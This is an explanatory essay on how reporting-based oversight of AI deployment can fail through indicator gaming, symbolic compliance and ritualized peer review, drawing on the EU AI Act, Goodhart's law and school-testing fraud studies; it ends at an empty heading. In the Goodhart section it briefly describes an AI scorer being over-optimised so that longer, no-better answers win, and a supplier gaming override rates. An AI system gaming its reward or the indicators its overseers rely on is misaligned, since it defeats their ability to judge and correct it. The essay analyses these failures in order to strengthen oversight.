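# Indicator gaming and ritualized peer review in reporting-based oversight of AI deployment

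## How reporting-based oversight works

In reporting-based oversight, organisations report on their own conduct and others review the reports, in place of direct inspection. Governments have long used it where inspectors are few and the conduct happens in thousands of places at once. Many plans for overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) in use also rely on it. Most of the reporting organisations are deployers, which use an AI system in their own work, rather than providers, which supply the system. A deployer sends in figures or fills in a form, a regulator or a group of other deployers reads it, and somebody revises the rules from time to time. How well this oversight works depends on how closely the reports match what deployers actually do.

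### From the case file to the regulator

Public employment offices in Poland are an example of this work. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and human rights, frontline staff interviewed unemployed people at a computer between 2014 and 2019. The software scored each entry from 0 to 8, and the total put the person in one of three profiles. Staff profiled every unemployed person in the country this way, and the profile determined what help a person could apply for. The study *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* describes the tool as only supposedly neutral and technical. HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, reported that 2% of the unemployed fell into the first profile, 65% into the second and 33% into the third, and that the rules made a profile difficult to change. The tool was a points table, much simpler than a current AI system, but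 it was already software that sorted people, used by an official who dealt with them directly.

Suppose an office of this kind now uses an AI system to recommend a category for each client, and a caseworker must approve or change every recommendation. (The office and its numbers are invented.) A caseworker opens the file of someone who has lost a warehouse job, sees the recommendation and approves it. The system records the time, the recommendation and the approval, but not whether the caseworker read the file. At the end of the quarter, the office counts 4,000 recommendations, of which staff changed 120. Its override rate, the share of AI outputs that a human reviewer changes or rejects, is therefore 3%. Headquarters pools the figures from forty offices and sends the regulator one percentage with a paragraph about staff training. The regulator compares the percentage with those of other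 agencies, asks about the ones that stand out, and perhaps rewrites its guidance for the following year.

A reported override rate shows almost nothing about the cases behind it. The office would report the same 3% whether the system made 120 mistakes and staff caught them all, or it made 800 and staff caught only 120.

### The experimentalist cycle

The fullest theory of why anyone would govern this way comes from Charles Sabel, of Columbia Law School, and Jonathan Zeitlin, a scholar of European governance. Sabel and Zeitlin (2007), in *Learning from Difference*, argued that the European Union (EU) had come to make its rules through a common design that neither the treaties nor the textbooks describe. They call it experimentalist governance, and it has four elements:

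1. Central and local bodies jointly set broad goals and measures of progress towards them. "Full employment" and "good water status" are two of the goals they mention. For the employment office, the goal might be that nobody loses help through a machine's error that an official could have caught.
2. Local bodies pursue the goals as they see fit. One office might have two caseworkers look at each doubtful case, while another gives staff more time per file.
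3. In return for that freedom, the local bodies report regularly on their performance, especially on the agreed indicators, and take part in a peer review that compares their results with those of others who tried different means.
4. The participants periodically revise the goals, the measures and the procedures themselves, and they bring in new participants whose views have come to seem indispensable.

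Sabel and Zeitlin insist that these are functions, not institutions. A formal peer review can perform several of them, and several bodies can perform one together. This implies, though they do not emphasize it, that the existence of a review committee is poor evidence that anyone is making comparisons.

The design appeals most where nobody knows in advance what good practice is. Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, call this condition strategic uncertainty, meaning that people can work out effective solutions only while pursuing them. *Experimentalist governance* (Sabel and Zeitlin, 2012) makes the same argument about goals, which officials must also discover while solving the problem. Human review of AI seems a fair example. It is unclear how many recommendations a caseworker can check in an hour before attention fails, or whether it helps to hide the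 recommendation until the caseworker has formed a view. A rule that fixed such things today would largely be a guess, and one that suited a benefits office might not suit a hospital. Offices that try different answers and compare them have some chance of finding out what works.

Sabel and Zeitlin attribute an older, opposing view to the political scientist Giandomenico Majone, that the rules for making markets should be nearly self-enforcing and too clear to be gamed. They reply that EU rules are increasingly contestable, meaning that those bound by them can rebut them with reasons. Drawing on work by Helleiner and Pagliari on financial regulation, they also argue that imposing closely harmonised standards where circumstances differ widely often produces "sham compliance". A uniform rule that does not fit encourages pretence, but a loose goal combined with self-reporting leaves more room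 to choose a flattering account. Determining which danger is greater in a given field requires evidence, and Sabel and Zeitlin conceded in 2011 that several of the cross-border schemes they described were too new for anyone to know how well they would work.

In this cycle, a false figure can affect offices other than the one that reported it, a weakness that ordinary inspection lacks. Participants learn in the fourth step only from the reports in the third, so if they accept a false figure, they may copy the practice that seemed to produce it.

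### What regulators would want to know

An indicator is a reported quantity or yes/no item that stands in for something harder to observe. Examples include the override rate and a ticked box for "staff have completed training".

Human oversight is the ability of people to notice when an AI system is wrong and to correct or stop it. Legislators rely on it as a safeguard because it lets an agency use a fallible system while a person remains answerable for the decision. A regulator cannot assess it from the case files, because an approval looks the same there whether the reviewer thought for ten minutes or approved by reflex.

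AI dependence is the degree to which an organisation or society could not carry on a function without AI, or could not change how AI performs it. An employment office that has let its experienced assessors go may be unable to classify clients by hand if the system fails. Another may have plenty of staff but be unable to change the scoring because only the supplier can. Dependence builds up slowly and can't be seen in any single decision, which is a reason to ask for reports on it over several years. It also limits oversight, because an office can hardly use its power to stop a system if it would then have to close.

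### Three ways the loop fails

Reports on oversight and dependence can go wrong in three ways, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

The people who report a number may manipulate it. If headquarters expects an override rate of about 5%, a caseworker can change a few harmless details each week until the rate reaches 5%. This is called gaming, which means improving an indicator without improving what it stands for. An outsider who independently repeats the measurement has a decent chance of exposing it.

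An organisation can also report truthfully without changing the conduct that the rule targets. An office may have an oversight policy, a named oversight officer and a training certificate for each caseworker, while the caseworkers still approve what the screen shows them, as they did before. Researchers call this symbolic compliance: the organisation adopts the visible forms a rule asks for and leaves the targeted conduct unchanged. The wider term is decoupling, which means a gap between stated policy and practice, or between practice and its intended result. Checking the figures again will not reveal the problem, because they are correct, so somebody has to watch the work or test it.

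Last, the review may lapse into ritualism, in which the panel carries out the procedures of oversight but loses sight of their purpose. The reports arrive on time, the panel meets, and members praise one another's good practices, but nobody finds a fault or changes a rule. This can happen even when the reports are honest and informative, because the problem is how the panel reads them. Ritualism also hides the other two failures, since a panel that never looks for faults will not find a manipulated number.

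### What deployers must report today

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains the largest body of new duties. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. These are either stand-alone systems for listed uses, such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, or systems embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices.

*Article 26*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lists the main duties of deployers. The employment office would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would have to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell clients that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. If it had reason to think the system posed a risk, it would have to suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority,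 the national regulator under the Act. It would also have to report any serious incident it identified, first to the provider.

Deployers send these reports only after noticing a problem. An office whose staff catch few errors will therefore have little to report, and its record will look like that of an office whose system makes few errors. The duty to suspend use also assumes that the office can manage without the system. Article 26 requires only one regular report on use, an annual report on post-remote biometric identification, which is the use of AI to identify people from recordings after the event.

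Public bodies must also register their use of most stand-alone high-risk systems in an EU database, under *Article 49* in the Commission's edition. The form in *Annex VIII* of the same edition asks for five items: the deployer's contact details, those of the person filing, a link to the provider's entry, and summaries of two impact assessments, one on fundamental rights and one on data protection. For law enforcement, migration and border control, the entry goes into a non-public section and contains only the first three. The fundamental rights assessment comes closest to a report on oversight. Under *Article 27* in that edition, public bodies, private providers of public services and certain other deployers must describe, before first use, how they will implement human oversight, and must notify the authority of the results. This tells the authority what the deployer plans to do. No item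 on the registration form measures how well the overseers perform or how far the deployer depends on the system, and none of these articles sets up the kind of comparison among deployers that is central to Sabel and Zeitlin's cycle.

In July 2026 lawmakers amended the Act through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its changes to registration and reporting are modest, and most of them lighten the load:

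- Providers who judge that their system falls outside the high-risk class, although it serves a listed use, must still register it. The Commission had proposed to drop this duty, and the law firm Cooley notes that Parliament and the Council refused. They cut two items from the form instead. The five items for public deployers stayed as they were.
- Deployers may fill parts of the fundamental rights assessment with cross-references to their data protection assessment.
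- The Commission will issue guidance with a voluntary template for providers' plans to monitor systems after sale, where the original Act provided for a binding one. Lawmakers wanted flexibility for providers. The likely price is plans that are harder to compare.
- Providers of high-risk systems under the direct supervision of the AI Office, a part of the Commission, will report serious incidents to that office.

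The same regulation delayed the high-risk rules, including Articles 26 and 27. They now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Lawmakers said the reason was that technical standards and national authorities were late. Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An employment office that bought its system in 2026 could therefore lawfully wait until the summer of 2030 to comply.

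Lawmakers did not postpone the part of the Act that contains the registration duty, but the duty has no practical effect yet. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to member states on the proposal, explained that until the classification rules apply, no system counts as high-risk, so nobody is subject to the duties that depend on that label. The final text postpones the same rules. As a result, no deployer has had to file under these duties, and no regulator has had such a filing to review. Not all the reviewers are in place either. When FPF, a privacy think tank, updated *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* in the summer of 2026, only a limited number of member states had notified the Commission of their contact points for the Act.

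One duty already applies to every deployer in the EU, but it doesn't require a report. Since February 2025, deployers have had to address how well their staff understand AI. Under the July amendment, they only have to help staff improve that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. A few reporting duties are in force elsewhere, including those in New York City's law on automated hiring tools.

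Most of the evidence on how such reporting fares must therefore come from older fields. European governments reported to one another on employment policy under the Open Method of Coordination (OMC), which steers national policies without binding law. *Recalibrating the Open Method of Coordination* (Borrás and Radaelli, 2010) reviewed the research on the method and found a mixed record. School accountability offers the firmest numbers on manipulation, because researchers could compare scores on tests that carried rewards and penalties with scores on tests that carried none. Companies publish long sustainability reports on their environmental and social conduct, which outsiders can sometimes compare with what the companies did. Applying these findings to AI is an inference, and it is weakest where the older fields had a second measure to check against and the overseers of AI do not yet have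 one.

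## Why indicators weaken under pressure

When an agency starts to judge people by a number, the number tends to stop tracking what it measured. This is usually called Goodhart's law. Three writers arrived at versions of it between 1975 and 1997. They wrote about different subjects, and some made stronger claims than others.

### Money, crime figures and university degrees

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England in the early 1970s, when central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. There are several ways to measure a country's money, and each bank chose the measure that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a repost of his own account, Goodhart grants that the oil shock and a property boom and bust would have disturbed them anyway.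 But he noticed that the worst breakdowns seemed to occur in the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that July, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it to control something. He meant it as a joke, and he says it rested on limited observation, not deeper analysis. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the law to the paper he gave there, later reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984).

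When Britain moved away from direct ceilings on bank lending in 1971, officials put their faith largely in ratios, such as the share of a bank's assets that it had to hold in liquid form. They hoped to restrain lending by making liquid assets scarce. But banks could manufacture liquid assets, as Goodhart (2014) recalled in *Competition and Credit Control*. A bank could adjust its interest rates so that a customer preferred to borrow through a commercial bill, a short-term IOU that counted as liquid, instead of an ordinary loan, which did not. The customer still got the money, and the bank now held more of the assets the ratio required. Banks could game the ratio this way without falsifying any records. In 1969 Goodhart had already advised against controlling banks' commitments to lend, because a commitment was "such an intangible, nebulous concept" that banks would easily get round the rule.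 The same concern applies to rules requiring human oversight of AI, which is at least as nebulous a concept.

Goodhart also said that officials who have set a target want to show that they met it, so they may tolerate manipulation when they notice it. People who quote him tend to leave this out. If he is right, the reviewers of a report can have their own reasons to accept a bad number.

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, the American social psychologist Donald Campbell (1976) proposed two "pessimistic laws": the more a quantitative indicator counts in public decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will corrupt the process it is meant to monitor. Goodhart's remark covers only the corruption of the indicator.

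Police clearance rates, the share of crimes solved, illustrate both laws. Officers under pressure to raise the rate could leave some complaints unrecorded, which makes the rate inaccurate. They could also offer a burglar caught in the act a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some he probably did not commit, which undermines justice itself. Campbell also drew on the sociologist Peter Blau's research in an employment office like the one in the example above, but without the software. Staff held quick, useless interviews when managers judged them by the number of cases handled, and concentrated on the people who were easiest to place when managers counted job placements.

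Campbell called this evidence "predominantly anecdotal" but took it seriously. Perhaps his best comparison is between votes and census figures in Chicago. Elaborate precautions protected the vote and hardly any protected the census, yet people trusted the census more, rightly, he thought. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas politicians had made little use of the census until shortly before he wrote. The number of safeguards around an indicator is therefore a poor guide to its reliability unless one also knows how much depends on it.

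The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997) that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was writing about the audit of British universities and, as McIntyre (2000) notes, restating the law after Keith Hoskin, who had applied it to accountability in general. Strathern's example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less the degree distinguishes one student from another, even if nobody cheats.

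Strathern's sentence is the strongest of these claims, and taken literally it is too strong. Goodhart said only that regularities "tend to" collapse, and Campbell treated the problem as a matter of degree. An indicator can lose only part of its value, so a regulator needs to know how much is left.

### Four ways the link breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished at least four mechanisms that people had treated as one. In their set-up, a regulator has a goal but can see only a proxy for it, and so acts on the proxy. The examples below are invented and again use the employment offices.

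The simplest variant of Goodhart's law, regressional Goodhart, comes from noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, anyone who picks the highest scores picks partly for luck. Suppose each of forty offices later learns of ten wrong recommendations among its cases, and staff in every office had an even chance of catching each one. The offices are equally good, but there is about a 90% chance that at least one of them caught eight or more. If the regulator holds that office up as a model, the others may copy habits that had nothing to do with its score, and next year its score will most likely be back near five.

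*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, suggests that this variant is the easiest to beat, since Bayesian statistics can discount an extreme score for the luck that probably went into it. This improves the estimate, but the top-scoring office still ranks first partly through luck, an effect that Manheim and Garrabrant say nobody can avoid with an inexact measure.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when pressure pushes a proxy outside the range in which its relationship to the goal was observed. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Override rates can fail in the same way. Among offices with rates between 1% and 5%, a higher rate may well go with more attentive staff. But if the system is wrong in 5% of cases and headquarters demands a rate of 15%, then even if staff catch every mistake, two thirds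 of their overrides must be rejections of correct recommendations, and the rate mostly counts new errors. *Embedded Agency* notes that such a change is hard to anticipate because it can come suddenly, and records from the ordinary range give little warning of it.

In causal Goodhart, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between an indicator and what it is meant to measure. Careful reviewers take longer over a file and catch more mistakes, so review time looks like a good proxy for care. The regulator therefore has the software lock the "approve" button for three minutes. Recorded time goes up everywhere, but careless reviewers spend the extra minutes on other things. The lock lengthens their reviews without making them more careful, so they catch no more mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of how AI models learn from an automatic scorer, describes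 the same problem. If informative answers happen to be long, the scorer may come to favour length, and selecting answers by score then yields longer answers that are no better.

Adversarial Goodhart requires someone whose aims differ from the regulator's. Manheim and Garrabrant classify Campbell's law as adversarial Goodhart, along with the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, an AI software supplier whose contract depended on a healthy override rate could deliberately let through a few absurd recommendations each week, which staff would reject in good faith.

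Of the four variants, only adversarial Goodhart involves gaming, so a regulator who finds that an indicator has become unreliable should not assume that anyone was dishonest. Searching for false entries would not help with the locked button, for example, because every recorded time is accurate. The variants often occur together, though. An office that knows the regulator rewards high scores may choose to report in whichever quarter chance raised its score the most.

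The damage that pressure does depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied a basic model in which the measure M equals the goal G plus a discrepancy. When the discrepancy follows a bell curve, Goodhart's law is very weak, and choosing high values of M does little harm. But when very large discrepancies are more common than very large values of G (formally, when the discrepancy has a thicker power-law tail), a higher M goes with a lower G among the top values of M. Oversight data may well fit this second case. Staff can catch no more mistakes than the system makes, but they can add harmless corrections almost without limit, so a regulator has some reason to examine the best figures most closely.

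### When only some of the work counts

Pressure on an indicator can also do harm even when the indicator stays perfectly accurate. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows how, using an economic model of a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In the model, pay makes people work harder and also shifts their attention from one duty to another.

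Holmstrom and Milgrom's plainest result concerns a builder renovating a house. The client can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worth nothing to the client. How burdensome the builder finds the work depends only on the total hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people will do a certain amount of work without any bonus, because up to a point they don't mind working. Under a fixed fee, the builder puts in that amount and is content to split it as the client wishes. If the client adds any bonus for punctuality, however small, the builder spends every hour on punctuality, because only those hours earn the bonus. Penalizing punctuality would be equally foolish, since the builder would then neglect it. So the best contract pays a flat fee with no incentive, even for a builder who doesn't mind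 financial risk.

A caseworker who reviews AI recommendations is in much the same position. The agency can easily count closed files but not careful checks. If it rewards closed files, checking will suffer. If it rewards overrides, the caseworker may look for recommendations to change and spend less time interviewing the client, which no indicator records. A similar problem arose in Blau's employment office without any AI.

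The result is extreme because an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other. In the more general version, the numerator of the formula for the best reward on the measured task is B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂. B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more measured and unmeasured work, C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the cost of further unmeasured effort rises as that effort increases. Weak incentives are best only when the tasks compete for attention, because C₁₂ is then positive and the best reward shrinks, sometimes below zero. When one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the reward should be stronger. For example, a caseworker who has to write the client a short explanation of each decision must read the file first, and is then more likely to spot a mistake, so rewarding good explanations might also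 improve the checking.

Holmstrom and Milgrom drew some evidence from fast-food chains such as McDonald's, which owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept what remained, whereas managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit, although the restaurants were otherwise very similar. Holmstrom and Milgrom argued that a franchisee owns the restaurant's future value and so has reason to protect it, but a manager on commission would chase this month's sales at its expense. The pattern fits their model, but they were explaining facts already known about pay inside firms. Applying the model to regulators and deployers requires a further inference.

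They also suggest changing the jobs instead of the pay, by giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. An employment office could judge one team on files closed and have a second team, with fixed salaries and no quota, check a share of the recommendations.

### An illustrative model of gaming

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention in a footnote that their approach could also cover manipulation of the measure, with incentives set to balance the waste from manipulation against the real work they encourage. A much simpler model, with invented numbers, illustrates this balance.

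Let an organisation report an indicator equal to e + g, where e is real effort on oversight and g is gaming. The regulator sees the sum and cannot see the parts. The organisation chooses e and g to maximise

b(e + g) + m·e − c_e·e²/2 − c_g·g²/2.

Here b is the outside pressure, meaning what the organisation gains from each extra point on the indicator, and m is its own motivation to do the real work. The costs c_e and c_g set how quickly real effort and gaming become expensive. The squares mean that the first bit of either is cheap and each further bit costs more. The organisation adds real effort until the next bit costs as much as it brings in, which happens when c_e·e = b + m. It adds gaming until c_g·g = b. Therefore

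e = (b + m)/c_e and g = b/c_g.

The table takes m = 2 and c_e = 4 throughout.

| Pressure (b) | Cost of gaming (c_g) | Real effort (e) | Gaming (g) | Reported figure | Share that is gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.75 | 57% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | two thirds |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | one fifth |

With no pressure (b = 0), the organisation makes a modest effort for its own reasons and reports it honestly. As b rises to 2, real effort doubles and the reported figure grows sixfold. Gaming then accounts for two thirds of the figure. Pressure can improve oversight by raising real effort even as it distorts the indicator, so evidence of gaming does not by itself show that a reporting scheme has failed. Schools provide the best evidence of how this works in practice.

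The last row changes only the cost of gaming. Real effort stays at 1, but gaming drops to one fifth of the report. Outside audits and random re-checks are the obvious ways to raise that cost. Easing the pressure would also reduce gaming, but it would reduce real effort too. Making real work easier also helps, because it raises the cost of gaming relative to real work. If better software halved c_e to 2 while c_g stayed at 1, an organisation under pressure of 2 would choose e = 2 and g = 2, and gaming would make up half of the report.

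When the regulator introduces good checks, the reported figure falls from 3 to 1.25, though oversight is exactly as good as before. Anyone who watches only the indicator will see a collapse and may be tempted to blame the checks.

Comparisons between organisations also become less reliable. An office that faces the same pressure but cares more (m = 4) and is strictly audited (c_g = 8) makes a real effort of 1.5 and games by 0.25, so it reports 1.75. The laxly audited office in the third row reports 3 but does a third less real work. If a peer review ranked the two by their reports, the office doing less real work would advise the other.

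Motivation does not appear in the formula for g, so a well-meaning organisation in this model games exactly as much as an indifferent one. Its report is more truthful only because it contains more real work. This result may be too cynical, since people who care about their work often dislike faking it. A higher c_g could represent that dislike.

In this model, the costs of e and g are separate and there are no other tasks, so real effort under pressure never takes time from other work, as it would in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. An office might double its checking of AI recommendations by spending less time with clients, and the table would show only the gain. The model also omits the staff hours gaming uses that could have gone into real work.

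The model also leaves out honest error. Real offices miscount, define overrides differently from one another and have lucky quarters, so a high figure is not enough to tell how much gaming went into it. The model treats m as fixed, although staff who come to see checking as a quota might care less about it. It also assumes that every point earns the same reward, whereas many real schemes set a threshold. If the required override rate is 5%, an office at 4.8% has a strong reason to game a little and an office at 9% has none, so gamed figures would cluster just above 5%.

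## How numbers are manipulated: school accountability

The No Child Left Behind Act (NCLB), which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002, required every American state to test its pupils, grade its schools on the results and act against schools that did not improve. Texas had run a similar system while Bush was governor, and Deming (2016) describes it as the blueprint for the federal law.

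Schools were judged by the share of pupils who reached "proficiency" in reading and mathematics, a pass mark that each state set for itself. According to *Accountability, Ability and Disability* (Figlio and Getzler, 2002), each subgroup in a school, such as pupils with disabilities, had to reach a minimum share, and every pupil was supposed to be proficient by 2014. A subgroup that missed the minimum could still meet the requirement if it cut the share of pupils below the pass mark by a tenth in a year, for instance from 60% to 54%. If a school kept missing its targets, its pupils could transfer elsewhere, and the authorities could eventually restructure it completely.

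A school judged by how many pupils reach a pass mark gains only when another pupil passes, not when a very weak pupil improves but still fails or a good one becomes excellent. In Chicago and New York, the sites of two of the most detailed studies, school staff also handled the answer sheets, much as a deployer's own staff would compile its reports on AI.

### Changing the answers

After tests in Chicago, staff "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones before sending the sheets to the central office. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) estimated how often staff went further and cheated. They had every answer that pupils gave on the city's multiple-choice tests from 1993 to 2000, covering more than 40,000 classes. They didn't have the sheets themselves, so they looked for two signs of cheating other than erasures.

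The first is a gain that does not last. If a teacher alters answers, scores jump that year and sag the next, because the pupils have learned nothing extra. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain from 0 to 1 against other classes in the same subject, grade and year, and computed

r₁² + (1 − r₂)²

where r₁ is the rank of this year's gain and r₂ the rank of the same pupils' gain a year later. A class at 0.95 this year and 0.10 the next gets 1.71. If an excellent teacher's class went from 0.95 to 0.60, it would get only 1.06.

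The other sign of cheating is an unusual pattern of answers. The quickest way to cheat is to fill in the same answers to a run of questions for many pupils, so Jacob and Levitt looked for identical blocks of answers that were improbable given the pupils' other scores. They also looked for classes that got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

Either trace can arise innocently. A class with somewhat odd answers was barely more likely than others to have a short-lived jump in scores, but such jumps were abruptly more common among classes with the very strangest answers. Jacob and Levitt extended the nearly flat trend from the middle of the range to the extreme and counted the jumps in excess of that trend as cheating. Depending on the cutoffs, they estimated that staff cheated on at least one of four tests in 3.4% to 5.6% of classes each year.

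The true share is probably higher. Jacob and Levitt tested the method by altering real answers. When they corrected three answers for a quarter of a class, the method detected only 4% of the cases. When they simulated the effect of a very good teacher, it raised a false alarm only 2% of the time.

In spring 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt check their suspicions by retesting more than 100 classes a few weeks after the official test, under conditions that ruled out cheating. On the official reading test, the likely cheaters had gained 28.8 points since the previous spring. Classes with large gains but ordinary answers, which Jacob and Levitt took to be well taught, had gained 20.6. The city average was 14.3, so both groups would have looked excellent in a published ranking. On the retest, the likely cheaters' gain fell to 12.6 points, while the other classes' gain was 21.1.

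Cheating also rose with the stakes. From 1996 Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it soon began to hold back low scorers in certain grades. In classes one standard deviation below the average, the two reforms raised the likelihood of cheating on a given test by 0.43 and roughly 0.65 percentage points, against a base rate of 1.1%. Cheating did not change significantly in classes one standard deviation above the average, which had little to fear from either rule. The city did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation in those years, so the threat alone seems to have been enough to increase cheating. Opportunity also mattered, as teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat than those who tested another teacher's pupils.

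### Rounding up at the pass mark

In New York the falsification was milder and far more common. High-school pupils there had to pass Regents exams in five core subjects to graduate. The exams were scored from 0 to 100, with pass marks of 55 and 65 for different diplomas. Teachers at the pupil's own school graded them, including the essays, and had to re-score mathematics and science papers that first scored between 60 and 64.

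Pupils who took the history exam were 14 times as likely to get 65 as 64, and those who took the English exam were five times as likely, according to Andrews (2016), writing for Stanford's school of education. Pupils could hardly aim for exactly 65, since only graders had the chart that turned raw points into a final score.

Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, estimated how many scores graders had raised on 1.6 million core exams from 2004 to 2010. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of pupils at each score, leaving out scores near the two pass marks, to estimate how many pupils would have received those scores without manipulation. Too few pupils scored just below each mark, and too many, by about the same number, scored at or just above it. Dee and colleagues estimated that teachers had inflated about 6% of all the exams,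 and 44% of those that would otherwise have fallen just short. Scores on the city's tests for younger pupils, which the state graded centrally, showed no such irregularity around the pass mark.

Dee and colleagues concluded that teachers inflated scores mostly to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing, and that this had become a norm. The evidence is against the explanation that schools were protecting their ratings. Teachers inflated 60% of near misses in 2001 and 2002, before NCLB and the city's own school grades existed, and 42% from 2008 to 2010, when both were in force. Schools that had missed their federal target the year before inflated 44.1%, and schools that had met it 43.8%. In an experiment that offered some schools bonuses for good results, the eligible schools inflated slightly less than the rest. The practice seems to have been limited to certain groups of teachers,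 because it persisted in a subject when the staff stayed and largely disappeared when they had all left.

So gaming can happen even when the reporting organisation is under no pressure, and a reviewer who checks only the offices with something to gain could miss much of it. For example, a caseworker who thinks an AI system treats clients harshly might distort the record out of kindness.

The Regents case also supports Goodhart's remark that officials may tolerate manipulation they have noticed. When newspapers exposed the pattern in February 2011, a state education official acknowledged that people had known of the anomalies for some time. The state then acted quickly, banning re-scoring that May. The share of near misses at the 65 mark that teachers inflated fell from between 62% and 73% in June 2010 to between 13% and 17% in June 2011. In June 2012 about half the high schools sent exams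 to central sites, where teachers from other schools graded them. Inflation disappeared at those schools but stayed at 12% at the rest. A year later every school used central grading, and inflation had ended everywhere.

Inflating scores did not help every pupil. Dee and colleagues estimated that an inflated score raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking the exams for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points, apparently because pupils moved on without mastering the introductory material. After the reforms, most pupils who narrowly failed retook the exam and eventually passed, and on average they knew the subject better by then.

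### Changing who counts

A school can raise its average score by influencing whose scores are counted. Florida schools could do this when the state introduced a new test in 1996–97, because pupils in most disability categories did not count towards a school's result and schools had considerable discretion over who belonged in those categories.

Figlio and Getzler followed pupils from kindergarten to eighth grade in six large Florida counties over eight school years, using more than four million yearly records. The share of pupils in exempt categories rose from 7.3% in 1991–92 to 8.8% just before the test was introduced, and then to 10.8% by 1998–99. Because the rise began before the test, these totals are weak evidence of its effect, and the grade in which pupils were reclassified is more informative. Fourth grade was the first year in which the test had consequences for the school. Among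 pupils eligible for free or reduced-price school lunches and not yet classified as disabled in third grade, the share who entered an exempt category by fourth grade rose from 3.3% before the test to 3.8% afterwards. For better-off pupils, it stayed at 1.9%. No other transition between elementary grades showed a significant change.

The estimated size of the overall effect depends heavily on the statistical model. Figlio and Getzler compared each pupil's classification over time and first estimated that the test raised the likelihood of being classified as disabled by 5.6 percentage points, but this estimate did not account for the rise already under way. Once they allowed poor and better-off pupils to follow separate trends, the effect on better-off pupils shrank to about one point, and the effect on poor pupils was about four points larger. In the two counties for which they also had test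 scores, the extra effect on poor pupils was only 1.6 points. The evidence for the direction of the effect is much stronger than the evidence for its size. Schools reclassified low scorers more than high scorers, and schools with many poor pupils did so most. Schools also became more likely to move weak pupils from a disability category that counted to one that did not, which is hard to explain by a general growth in diagnosis.

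This sort of gaming changes a child's education as well as a school's rating. It also costs money, since schools spent on average 1.9 times as much on a pupil in special education as on other pupils. Deming notes that schools can also remove low scores more crudely, by encouraging weak pupils to drop out.

NCLB narrowed the loophole by setting a separate target for pupils with disabilities. Figlio and Getzler predicted that schools would then have the opposite incentive, to classify able pupils with mild dyslexia as disabled and so raise that subgroup's results. The Every Student Succeeds Act, which later replaced NCLB, requires 95% participation in testing and limits alternative tests for pupils with severe cognitive disabilities to 1% of pupils. These rules limit how far schools can change their results by choosing who takes the standard test. An override rate is open to similar manipulation,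 because an office that decides which AI recommendations go to a human reviewer can change the rate without any reviewer behaving differently.

### Concentrating on pupils near the line

Some gaming breaks no rules. Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, examined which Chicago pupils gained after the city's 1996 accountability reforms and later after NCLB. Scores rose among pupils in the middle of the range. The weakest pupils did no better than before in reading or mathematics, and the evidence of gains among the strongest was mixed. The researchers inferred that the level of the pass mark determines how teachers divide their time among pupils of different ability. They did not observe teachers, so this is an interpretation, but it fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's account of workers who shift effort towards whatever the employer rewards.

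Whether this counts as gaming is debatable. The pupils near the line did score higher, and a government that sets a pass mark has arguably asked schools to get pupils over it. But parents of the weakest pupils can't tell from a rising pass rate whether their own children are learning more. If a regulator required every office to catch 80% of an AI system's errors, managers might likewise send help to the offices at 75% and give up on those at 40%.

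### Score inflation and how to detect it

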